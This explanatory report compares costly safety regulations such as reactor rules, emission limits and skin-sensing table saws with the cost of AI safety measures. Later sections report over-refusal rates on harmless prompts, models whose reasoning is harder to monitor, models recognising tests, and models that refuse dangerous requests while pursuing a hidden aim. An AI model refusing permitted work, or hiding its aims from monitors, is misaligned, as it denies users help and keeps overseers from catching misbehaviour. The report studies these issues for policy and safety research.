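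Drug companies instead rely on patents to recover their costs. Most of the cost of a new medicine comes before the first sale, and making another pill is usually cheap. A patent keeps competitors from copying the drug for a limited time, so the company can charge far more than the cost of manufacture and recover its spending on trials. Longer trials use up part of the patent's life, and in 1984 Congress allowed companies to regain some of the lost time. Without exclusive rights of some kind, the company that paid for the trials would have to compete with companies that copied the drug and had no trials to pay for.

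Health insurance also helps keep drug prices high, because patients and doctors are less sensitive to a price that someone else pays. But insurance can't explain how the 1962 law survived its first years, since most Americans then paid for prescriptions themselves. It is more relevant to recent decades, when trials have been far more expensive.

Approval before sale may have mattered more than any of these. A drug company can't undercut its competitors by skipping trials, because the FDA won't let it sell the drug without them. Nuclear utilities also needed a licence before they could operate a reactor. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and regulators step in afterwards if something is wrong. Requiring approval removes the competitive advantage of avoiding a safety cost, but only in the market the regulator controls. It also gives the regulator great leverage late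 in a project, when the company has already spent most of the money.

That leverage helps explain how nuclear costs could rise so far. Utilities that began reactors in 1974 or 1975 expected an overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt. The estimate was $1,132 when the plants were half finished and $2,160 when they were 90% complete. At each of these later stages, a utility had already spent heavily and only had to decide whether to pay for the remainder, so finishing often looked cheaper than starting something else. Nobody in government had to propose a rule that would openly double the cost of a reactor. The 1962 drug law also passed without an agreed estimate of its effect on development costs. These histories show that governments can impose very large costs gradually, but they are weaker evidence of whether a legislature would vote for a cost of that size if it knew the figure beforehand.

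Scrubber costs were easier to predict than the cost of reactor safety rules, and for years the scrubber standard applied only to new plants. Utilities could keep running old plants while they built cleaner ones, so the extra cost reached customers slowly. Utilities got less relief from reactor safety rules, because regulators often applied them to plants already running or half built.

How much a safety requirement could add to costs depended on what alternatives buyers had. A patient with a serious illness may have no substitute for an effective drug, and no competing utility could legally build a new coal plant to a weaker federal standard. But a utility considering a reactor could build a coal plant instead. Komanoff calculated that a nuclear plant could cost 20 to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still break even, because its fuel cost less. By the 1980s, nuclear plants cost at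 least twice as much to build as coal plants.

The safety rules stayed in force and reactors that met them kept running, but utilities stopped ordering new reactors and continued to burn coal. A mandate for safer AI could have the same result if it made safe systems very expensive but left buyers free to use something else.

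## Expensive requirements that were delayed, weakened or dropped

Reactor safety rules, drug trials and scrubbers were costly requirements that took effect. A list of only such requirements is a biased sample, because a rule that costs too much may never take effect.

Suppose officials considered 100 rules over several decades. Eighty would have added less than 10% to the price of a product, and 70 of those took effect. Twenty would have at least doubled the price, and only 2 of those took effect. Officials dropped nine in ten of the expensive rules, but someone who looks only at the 72 rules in force will find 2 expensive ones and may conclude that governments can impose such costs. The same 72 rules would be in force if officials had considered only two expensive rules and adopted both, so we can't tell these histories apart without knowing about the rules that failed.

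The bias also affects studies of the rules that were adopted. Officials often weaken a costly rule before it takes effect, and later studies measure the cost of the weaker version.

### The emission limits planned for 1975 and 1976

Congress wrote limits on car exhaust into the Clean Air Act of 1970. By the 1975 model year, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had to fall to a tenth of the levels allowed in 1970. Nitrogen oxides had to fall to 0.4 grams per mile a year later, and cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Chen and colleagues note that Congress deliberately chose limits that existing technology could not meet and based them on health rather than cost.

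In 1972 the EPA forecast a cost of $200 to $300 per car, about 5 to 8% of the price of a car, based on Simons's average for 1970 (about $3,900 in 1972 dollars). The expected increase in fuel use added nearly another 5%, bringing the total to perhaps 10 to 13%, not counting any loss of drivability.

The law let the EPA postpone each deadline by a year if carmakers showed that meeting it wasn't technically feasible. According to Freeman, the companies argued that existing technology couldn't meet the limits, and they got their extensions. In public they complained more about cost. Chrysler and the oil company Mobil bought full-page newspaper advertisements in 1973 to argue that drivers would pay a lot for little benefit. Some people suspected Chrysler of stalling, because it spent only 10 to 16% as much on emission research as General Motors and Ford.

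In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit for cars to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA still granted waivers, which let about a third of petrol cars from model years 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, twice the normal limit. Small American makers such as American Motors could also get a waiver for nitrogen oxides.

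Doubts about the technology explain much of this retreat. In the mid-1970s, the parts needed to control nitrogen oxides still wore out too quickly. Once carmakers had largely solved this problem, the retreat stopped, and attempts to roll back the limits for 1983 failed. California limited nitrogen oxides to 0.4 grams per mile from 1982, and the federal limit matched this in 1994, 18 years later than Congress had first planned.

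Price is a weaker explanation for the delay. When the postponed limits took effect, emission controls cost 6 to 9% of the price of a 1981 car, close to what the EPA had forecast for the original limits. Americans therefore accepted in 1981 roughly the cost they had put off in 1975. However, meeting the original limits on schedule might have cost far more than the EPA expected, because nobody yet had a durable way to meet them.

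### The seat belt interlock

The ignition interlock on 1974 cars was a much cheaper requirement, and it failed sooner. NHTSA wanted to protect people who didn't fasten their belts. It let carmakers choose between automatic protection, such as airbags, and ordinary belts with an interlock, and nearly all chose the interlock. A sensor in each front seat detected an occupant, a switch detected an unfastened belt, and a small circuit then kept the engine from starting.

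Even at a generous $100, these parts would have cost under 3% of the price of a 1970 car, and the true cost was probably well below that. But drivers hated the interlock. A heavy shopping bag on the passenger seat or a faulty sensor could keep the car from starting, and many owners disconnected theirs. In October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

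The price of the parts leaves out nearly all of the interlock's burden on drivers. Suppose a driver started her car three times a day and would have paid five cents each time to avoid the interlock. The nuisance would have cost her about $55 a year, or $220 over four years, which is 6% of the price of a 1970 car. The parts could have made up at most half that share.

Inconvenience may also provoke more opposition than an equal loss of money, because a driver notices it on every trip. Airbags cost more than interlocks, yet the airbag requirement survived. A buyer pays for an airbag once, as a small part of the car's price, and then doesn't have to do anything.

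### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat table, and people who push wood towards it sometimes lose fingers. A remedy was invented in 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. SawStop sells saws that detect contact with flesh and stop the blade before it causes a serious injury.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency that regulates household products, began work on a safety rule for table saws in October 2011. In 2017 it proposed a performance standard that would let manufacturers choose how to meet it (Federal Register, 2025). The blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe, standing in for a finger, that approached it at one metre per second. This would give the saw about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react.

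For the cheapest saws, the added cost would have passed the threshold for a substantial alignment tax. In 2017 the CPSC expected the price of small benchtop saws, some of which sold for under $200, to rise by roughly $200 to $500. Adding $200 to a $150 saw raises its price by 133%, and the safety equipment then makes up 57% of the new price. Both percentages would have been much lower for a professional saw that already cost thousands of dollars.

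An average across all saws would hide the effect on hobbyists and small contractors, who buy the cheapest models. Freeman quotes A. Alan Post, California's legislative analyst, who raised a similar worry about clean-air measures in 1973. Post warned that controls which make essential travel unaffordable for a significant number of people "are not politically acceptable", and thought low-income workers would need an exemption or a subsidy.

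The CPSC issued a revised proposal in November 2023, announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule, and withdrew it on September 29. In the withdrawal notice, the agency cited no new evidence about injuries or prices and gave no reason except that it no longer intends to issue the rule.

CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* gives reasons for several withdrawals. Under new leadership, the agency objected to rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition" and to what it called "unscientific ideological agendas".

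The complaint about competition had some basis, because SawStop held patents on the technology and had used them to keep a rival Bosch saw off the American market. A mandate could have given SawStop great power over other saw makers, but in 2024 the company had offered to give up a key patent if the rule took effect. Buyers who wanted the protection could already pay for it, which supports the argument about choice. The CPSC had earlier estimated that the rule's benefits, mainly avoided injuries, would exceed its costs.

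Consumer advocates called the withdrawal "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*. The change of leadership best explains the timing, but it doesn't explain why the agency had failed to finish the rule in the previous 14 years. The high cost of compliance probably helped opponents throughout.

### Carbon capture at power plants

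The EPA's May 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants relied on carbon capture. A capture system passes the plant's exhaust through a liquid solvent that binds carbon dioxide. Steam heats the solvent to release the gas, and compressors push it through a pipeline to underground storage.

Coal plants that would still be running in 2039 had to cut their emission rate by 88.4% by January 2032, a reduction based on capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide. Those due to close before 2039 could burn 40% natural gas instead, and those due to close before 2032 were exempt. New gas plants that ran most of the time also faced a limit based on 90% capture by January 2032.

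The NETL study estimated that a new coal plant would cost about $1,562 per kilowatt to build without carbon capture and roughly $2,900 with 90% capture, an increase of about 85%. Capture raised the cost of electricity by about 80%, from 6.4 to about 11.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a new gas plant, capture more than doubled the cost of construction but raised the cost of electricity by only about 40%, because most of the cost of gas power is fuel. These are design estimates from 2007, and newer capture systems use less energy. But capture could raise the cost of electricity by a larger percentage at an old coal plant whose owner has already paid for its construction, because its electricity is cheaper to begin with.

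Energy use accounts for much of the cost of carbon capture. NETL estimated that a coal plant converts about 38% of the energy in its fuel to electricity without capture and 26% with it. A plant with capture would therefore have to burn nearly 50% more coal to deliver the same power, while a scrubber needs up to about 1.5% more. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, listed this energy use among the obstacles to capture in its comments to the EPA and supported the repeal on this point (APPA 2025).

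A tax credit would have moved much of the cost from electricity customers to taxpayers. It pays up to $85 per tonne of stored carbon dioxide for 12 years. A new coal plant would capture about a tonne for each megawatt-hour it delivered, so the credit would be worth about 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. NETL's figure for the extra cost, 5.3 cents, is about 8 cents after inflation, so in theory the credit could cover all of it while it lasted. The EPA (2024) described capture as "an available and cost-effective control technology" and took the credit into account when it judged the cost reasonable. Two years later, in a fact sheet, the EPA (2026) counted the money taxpayers would no longer spend on the credit as a benefit of repeal.

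The limits also raised serious technical doubts. The EPA's proposal to repeal them (EPA, 2025) focused on Boundary Dam Unit 3, a coal-fired unit in Saskatchewan that has captured carbon dioxide since 2014. The unit captured 89.7% in a three-day test but never more than 63% over a calendar year between 2015 and 2022. Its capture system usually treated only about three quarters of the exhaust, and in some years it was available only 58% of the time.

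The operator later improved the system so that it could treat 95% of the exhaust and remove 87% of the carbon dioxide from that portion, or about 83% of the total. In 2024 the system was available about 85% of the time. If it had run at the improved rate whenever it was available, it would have captured about 70% of the carbon dioxide that year, well below the 90% that the limits relied on.

Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), disagreed with the EPA's conclusion. They argued that engineers had adequately demonstrated 90% capture and that its cost was reasonable even on the assumptions in the repeal proposal. Both sides could cite Boundary Dam, because one emphasised the equipment's effect on the exhaust it treated and the other the plant's total emissions.

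Twenty-seven states and many industry groups also challenged the 2024 limits in court, but a federal appeals court and then the Supreme Court refused to suspend the limits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the challengers were likely to win on at least some points. The appeals court heard arguments in December 2024 but agreed to put the case on hold after the change of administration, and no court decided whether the limits were lawful.

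The EPA signed the repeal on September 14, 2026. It takes effect on November 16, according to *Environmental Protection Agency*, GAO's review of the procedure. Environmental and public health groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*), and states and cities filed another lawsuit on October 1. The appeals court had not ruled on the states' case by early November (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported the repeal of the capture standards (Lutz and Lawrence 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*).

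The EPA said the limits would impose unreasonable costs and relied on technology that companies couldn't deploy quickly enough. It estimated savings of up to $310 billion. On the same day, it proposed to repeal the remaining carbon dioxide limits for power plants, which include a weaker capture standard for new coal plants. It expected that repeal to save $370 million in compliance costs over 20 years, about a thousandth as much. Cost can't be the main motive for the second proposal, in which the agency argued that Congress had never authorised it to regulate power plants because of climate change.

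### Cost, inconvenience, technical doubt and politics

The table compares the four cases. The percentages are markups, and all are rough.

| Requirement | Added cost | Main objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limits for 1975–76 | 5–8% of a car's price, plus fuel worth nearly 5% | Technology not ready, cost | Postponed to 1980–81, one limit loosened |
| Seat belt interlock | under 3% of a car's price | Inconvenience | Banned as a requirement after about a year |
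| Skin-sensing table saws | over 100% for the cheapest saws | Cost, consumer choice, competition | Withdrawn before adoption |
| Carbon capture | about 80% on new coal power and 40% on new gas power, before the tax credit | Unproven at 90%, cost, deadline | Repealed before the 2032 deadline, lawsuits pending |

Officials' and companies' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives, partly because the law determines which reasons count. In the early 1970s, carmakers could get an extension only by showing that the emission limits were infeasible. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can base a power plant limit only on technology that is "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. An administration that disliked the 2024 limits for any reason would therefore have had good cause to dispute whether the technology was demonstrated and what it cost. Congress did not need to make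 any such finding to end the seat belt interlock.

Technical doubt probably mattered most for the car emission limits, and inconvenience is enough to explain why the interlock was dropped. Politics best explains the timing of the other two reversals, since the CPSC and the EPA both changed course under new leadership. Cost probably made both rules easier targets. If skin-sensing saws had cost only $10 more, manufacturers would have had less reason to resist the rule for 14 years.

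The long deadline for the power plant limits also affected the outcome. Companies had until 2032 to build capture systems and pipelines, but two presidential elections fell between the rule and its deadline. A long lead time makes compliance cheaper, but it also gives opponents more chances to repeal a rule before companies have spent much on it. Companies that have already paid to comply may be less interested in repeal, since it would mainly help competitors that haven't.

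The size of the markup alone does not distinguish these rules from the ones that survived. The interlock was dropped even though its markup was under 3%, while car buyers pay a markup of about 17% for safety and emission equipment. Reactor safety rules stayed in force even though they added about 70% to the cost of nuclear electricity. The largest markups on finished products in the table, for the cheapest table saws and new coal power with capture, would have exceeded those of every surviving requirement, and neither rule took effect. This suggests that governments may rarely manage to impose markups near 100% on a finished product, but two cases are very weak evidence, especially since a change of administration came just before both reversals.

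These four cases were chosen because the government retreated, so they can't show how often expensive rules fail. To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of every rule that officials seriously considered, with its forecast cost and what became of it. It would have to include ideas that officials never proposed because they expected to lose, and those leave few records. The four cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of cost. They span half a century and involve a law written by Congress, a device that annoyed drivers every day, a patented invention and a dispute over climate policy.

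The costs of dropped rules are also harder to check than the costs of rules that took effect. The CPSC's estimate for table saws was a forecast, and mass production might have brought the actual cost below it. If the cost of skin-sensing equipment had fallen by about half, as the cost of Ford's airbags did, the markup on a $150 saw would have dropped from 133% to about 67%, in the same range as scrubbers and below the threshold for a substantial alignment tax.

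## What safety measures cost the AI models that exist today

AI developers already use some safety measures that no law requires. They train finished models to refuse harmful requests, and some run a second system that checks what the model writes. The training mainly reduces performance, while the checking mainly uses more computation. These effects are easier to verify than the forecasts for table saws and carbon capture, because people have built and tested these systems.

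### The loss from safety training

Researchers usually give a model a set of general tests, train it for safety and then repeat the tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the score before safety training minus the score afterwards. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly before and 57% after, the tax is 3 percentage points. A negative tax means the model improved. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same subtraction for tests of reasoning but counts an improvement as zero tax. If one model loses 4 points and another gains 4, the average tax is therefore zero under the first definition and 2 points under the second.

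A drop in test scores doesn't convert directly into money. Most experiments on safety training report only the scores, which isn't enough information to convert the drop into extra computation using Leike's method. A model might regain 3 points by reasoning slightly longer, or it might be unable to regain them with any amount of computation.

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the tax experimentally, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The next year, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to give answers that human raters preferred. It scored lower than GPT-3 on some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's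 original training text into the new training recovered much of the loss. The new training used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered their smaller models' scores on many tests. Their larger models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), did as well as before or better. These chat models answered more or less immediately. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can disrupt that reasoning.

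### Reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had trained an ordinary model to reason, which raised the model's average score on three maths and science tests but also made it much more likely to answer harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. They compared SafeChain, a set of examples whose responses contain long reasoning, with DirectRefusal, a set in which each response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer at each stage.

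| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the model's score by 7 points, nearly a third of what it had gained from reasoning training. DirectRefusal lowered it by 31 points, more than the whole gain. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so counting only the computation would miss almost all of the cost, just as pricing the parts of a 1973 car misses its lost drivability.

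The averages are less precise than they look because one of the three tests, a school mathematics competition called AIME24, has only 30 questions. The fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain training amounts to three questions. The results also varied between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain training lowered the score of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by only 1 point. LIMO, another open model, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own reasoning.

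SafeChain found that training on its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement. Both results may depend on details of the training. Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples and describe their procedure as simplified. A commercial developer can mix in ordinary tasks, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so the 31-point loss is better evidence of how much careless safety training can reduce performance than of how much loss is unavoidable.

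Researchers have since tried many ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists several, including freezing the parameters most important to reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods it covers still leave a slight loss. It also defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. That is too strong, because some of Anthropic's larger models improved after such training in 2022.

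### Reducing the loss

Sun and colleagues treat much of the tax as a kind of forgetting. Each training step computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors fastest. A step that makes the model safer may also change parameters it needs for other tasks.

The method first computes gradients on small samples of general tasks, using 100 to 200 examples of each kind. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions and applies the rest. Suppose a model had two parameters, its general ability depended only on the first, and the safety gradient was (3, 4). The method would apply (0, 4), which is 80% as long as the original step. Young's formula also gives 80%, because τ is 0.36 for these two directions. The directions that general abilities depend on change during training, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

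Sun and colleagues tested it on two open models, using two rounds of safety training. The table averages their six tests of general ability, weighted equally.

| Model | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After safety training with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

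With the new method, the tax fell from about 5 points to 2 for Qwen and from about 6 to 1.4 for Llama. Average scores on the four safety tests barely changed, so the models didn't keep their abilities by learning less about safety.

The improvement required more computation. In a comparison using a single round of training, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes and the new method took 2 hours 56 minutes, or 61% longer. The older remedy, mixing in general data, took more than twice as long as ordinary safety training. If safety training uses about 2% of the computation needed to train a model, as it roughly did for InstructGPT, making it 61% longer adds about 1.2% to the total. That would be a small increase for recovering several points, but the largest model Sun and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters. The method also protects only the kinds of ability that developers think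 to sample.

Developers can also start safety training earlier, while the model is still learning from general text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a tempting but harmful option and choose a safe one.

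The researchers then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions about scenarios they covered, and from 40% to 6% on other questions. After all the models went through the same later training, those trained on the synthetic documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower on seven general tests than the ordinary model, which averaged 49%. The loss varied by test. In the model trained on the documents throughout, scores on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while its ability to follow instructions didn't change.

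Adding 1% more text adds about 1% to the computation for training, plus the cost of having other models write the documents. Tice and colleagues also tried adding only a short extra stage at the end of training, about 0.2% of the total text. This worked nearly as well. After later training, the model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen such documents from the start.

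The team trained each version only once because training is expensive, so a loss of 2 points may be partly due to chance. The models are also far behind the leading ones, and were too weak for realistic tests in which an AI system uses tools and works on long tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same documents would cause a larger or smaller loss in a leading model.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

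Safety training can also make a model less useful even if it loses no abilities. The model may refuse a harmless question because it is worded like a dangerous one. For example, it may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares four open models with altered copies that have lost most of their tendency to refuse. It tests them on harmless prompts that sound sensitive, translated into several languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts in the hardest set that the original models refused, with 100 prompts per language.

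| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 |

The altered copies refused at most 5% of the same prompts, so safety training caused most of these refusals. Differences of a few points between languages could be chance, but Gemma's refusal rate was much higher in each of the other languages than in English. These prompts are extreme, however, and in a milder set the original models refused 1 to 3% of prompts in English and at most 8% in the other five languages.

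Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one sometimes gave less usable detail than the altered copy. Yoon and colleagues also had another AI model judge which version's answer was more helpful. They define "Safety Cost" as the rate at which the judge preferred the altered copy, so 50% means no preference. For Gemma it was about 18% in English and 37% on average in the other five languages.

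The safety-trained Gemma won most comparisons even outside English. But removing its refusals also damaged the altered copy, which averaged 62% on general tests, compared with 66% for the original. The measure is therefore more reliable for comparing languages than for estimating the total loss. On requests that don't sound sensitive, the average gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma and from 11 to zero for Qwen2.5.

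Llama showed almost no gap on average, and Qwen3's gap was reversed, with a higher cost in English. Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3's safety training doesn't take effect in other languages. Their figures give this explanation only modest support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 7% of dangerous requests in English and 3 to 10% in the other languages.

A worldwide average would hide the burden on Vietnamese or Arabic speakers, and a rule that showed little burden in English tests could impose a much larger one in other languages.

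### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reasoning models can be checked in a way that older models couldn't, because a person or a second AI model, called a monitor, can read their written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the reasoning were usually much better at detecting misbehaviour than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers.

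Written reasoning is more informative in some models than in others. A larger model performs more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, varying the computation used for initial training by a factor of a hundred. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that had similar test scores.

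A small model that reasons for a long time can match a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total. With the same computation, the large model could reason for longer and would score slightly higher. OpenAI calls this penalty a monitorability tax. A developer who wants the easier monitoring can either use more computation to reach the same capability or accept slightly less capability for the same computation.

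In a hypothetical example with invented prices, a large model costs 4 cents per thousand words of reasoning and needs a thousand words to solve a problem, while a smaller model costs 1 cent per thousand words but needs six thousand. The smaller model costs 6 cents per problem instead of 4, a markup of 50%, and the user probably waits longer for the answer. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as "small", which is too vague to convert into a markup. OpenAI also didn't count waiting time, trained each model only once, and measured capability only in maths, science and coding.

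The 2025 result may also underestimate how much capability newer models would lose. OpenAI's system card for a later model, Astra, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 LessWrong post). If the most capable models are also becoming the hardest to monitor, developers may have to give up more capability to get readable reasoning.

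Developers may be able to avoid part of this tax through training. They sometimes train a model to reason more briefly, which saves money but can remove steps that a monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, then trained it again with rewards for reasoning that carries more information about the answer.

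On a set of science questions, the second training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings. If the first training had cut the reasoning from 1,000 words to 600, keeping 80% of the savings would mean writing 680 words, or 13% more than 600. Going back to 1,000 words would mean writing 67% more. On competition maths, the second training recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

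The loss of monitorability was small, though. An AI judge rated the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average on the science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. Recovering 56% of that loss means gaining less than 0.2 points. Restoring a model whose reasoning had become mostly unreadable could require a much larger tradeoff.

### Anthropic's misuse filters

The clearest figures from a commercial product are for Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations and block those that could help people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

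The first version of the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic estimated this from the price of processing a random sample of real requests. The filters also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

By the definitions used for cars and power plants, 23.7% is a markup on running costs and falls in the middle band. For the developer in the earlier example, which spends $100 million on training and $400 million on running its model, the filters would add about $95 million, a 19% markup on total cost. If wrongly refused requests are worth as much as any others, refusing them also removes about 0.4% of the product's value. That loss probably falls mostly on chemists and biologists, whose ordinary questions are more likely to resemble dangerous ones.

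The extra computation then dropped sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% for the 2026 version, and puts refusals of harmless requests at 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The technical paper behind it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), explains how the company achieved these figures.

Anthropic first replaced the filter, which checked questions and answers separately, with a single classifier that checks each answer together with its question. The new version was more effective but cost about 50% more.

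The company then added a classifier to screen every conversation first. It costs about a third as much to run as the main classifier and passes on only about 10% of conversations. Together with newer models and other efficiencies, this made the filter 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier. Suspicious conversations now go to a better classifier instead of being refused immediately, so the first stage can flag some harmless ones without annoying users.

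Finally, Anthropic replaced the screening model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main AI model already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no additional computation. The complete system is more than 40 times cheaper to run than the single classifier.

These figures roughly agree. If the single classifier cost 50% more than the original filters, its overhead would be about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. The match is only approximate because the overhead depends on which model the filter protects. Anthropic's 1% is for Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, and the same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

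The two refusal rates are not perfectly comparable either. The first is an increase in refusals in a small sample. The second comes from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of a month's traffic that the system flagged during a "shadow deployment", in which a filter assesses real conversations without affecting them. Still, the cost fell too far for these differences to explain most of the drop.

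The filter's computing overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, much faster than airbag costs fell along their learning curve. The overhead fell because Anthropic redesigned the filter, much as carmakers recovered fuel economy in 1975 by switching to catalysts. A mandate's estimated cost would have been more than 20 times higher if it were based on the 2025 filter instead of the 2026 version. These filters cover a narrow group of dangers, so Anthropic's experience doesn't show that a system covering every kind of harmful behaviour would add as little overhead.

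### Intended and unwanted losses

Some safety measures are meant to make a model less capable. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work that kept models from learning chosen technical topics by filtering their training data. If a developer removed material about cyberattacks in this way and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 80% to 70%, that drop would be intended.

The developer wanted the model to be worse at hacking, so the 10-point drop between the two scores shouldn't be counted as an alignment tax. An alignment tax would be a decline in a skill the developer wanted to keep, such as ordinary programming or finding and repairing security flaws. Measuring it would require separate tests of those skills on versions of the model trained with and without the removed material.

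A similar distinction applies to cars. When a regulator requires a device that keeps a car below a legal top speed, the lost speed is intended. If the device also makes the car slow to accelerate onto a motorway, that side effect is a performance penalty.

Removing a dangerous skill from a model can also hurt legitimate users. Security companies attack their own clients' networks to find weaknesses, so a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to them, and they might pay more for one that kept the skill. They would oppose a government that required such removals, even if the model's scores on every other test stayed the same.

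The other measures also combine the two kinds of loss. A filter that is meant to block requests for help with a weapon can also block a chemistry student's homework. DirectRefusal made s1.1-32B much less likely to answer harmful questions, as intended, but it also made the model worse at maths, which was not intended. A single score that combines safety and usefulness can hide this difference, and so can a test of general knowledge that includes questions about dangerous subjects.

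### Safer behaviour and safer aims

Most of these measures change how a model responds to particular requests, whereas alignment in Christiano's sense concerns what the model is trying to do. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still pursue an aim of its own on a long task. Anthropic's filters would add about 1% to the model's running costs whether or not it had such an aim, because they check for dangerous content from the user or the model.

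Tice and colleagues come closer to measuring aims, because their scenarios cover deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. But each scenario is a short question with two possible answers, and choosing the right one is much easier than behaving well over weeks of work with access to money and computers. The researchers warn against relying on their method alone to make a system safe.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal a bad aim if the model writes it down, but a clean record doesn't show that the model has no such aim. OpenAI notes that models may increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that when models behave well, researchers have fewer examples of bad behaviour to test a monitor on. A developer could pay the monitorability tax for years, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the monitor would have caught a model that was hiding something.

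## What safer AI designs are projected to cost

Today's safety training and filters are fairly cheap, but they might not stop a much more capable system from pursuing its own goals. Researchers who worry about this have proposed networks whose workings people can understand, systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and AI that makes predictions but has no goals. Others want models to keep reasoning in readable text, even if other ways of reasoning would cost less.

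Proving anything about the safety of an ordinary neural network is hard. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), most designs that aim for safety from the start therefore avoid neural networks or add assumptions that differ significantly from how leading models are normally trained. Developers have spent years making the normal method efficient, so a new design probably starts at a disadvantage even if it isn't inherently expensive.

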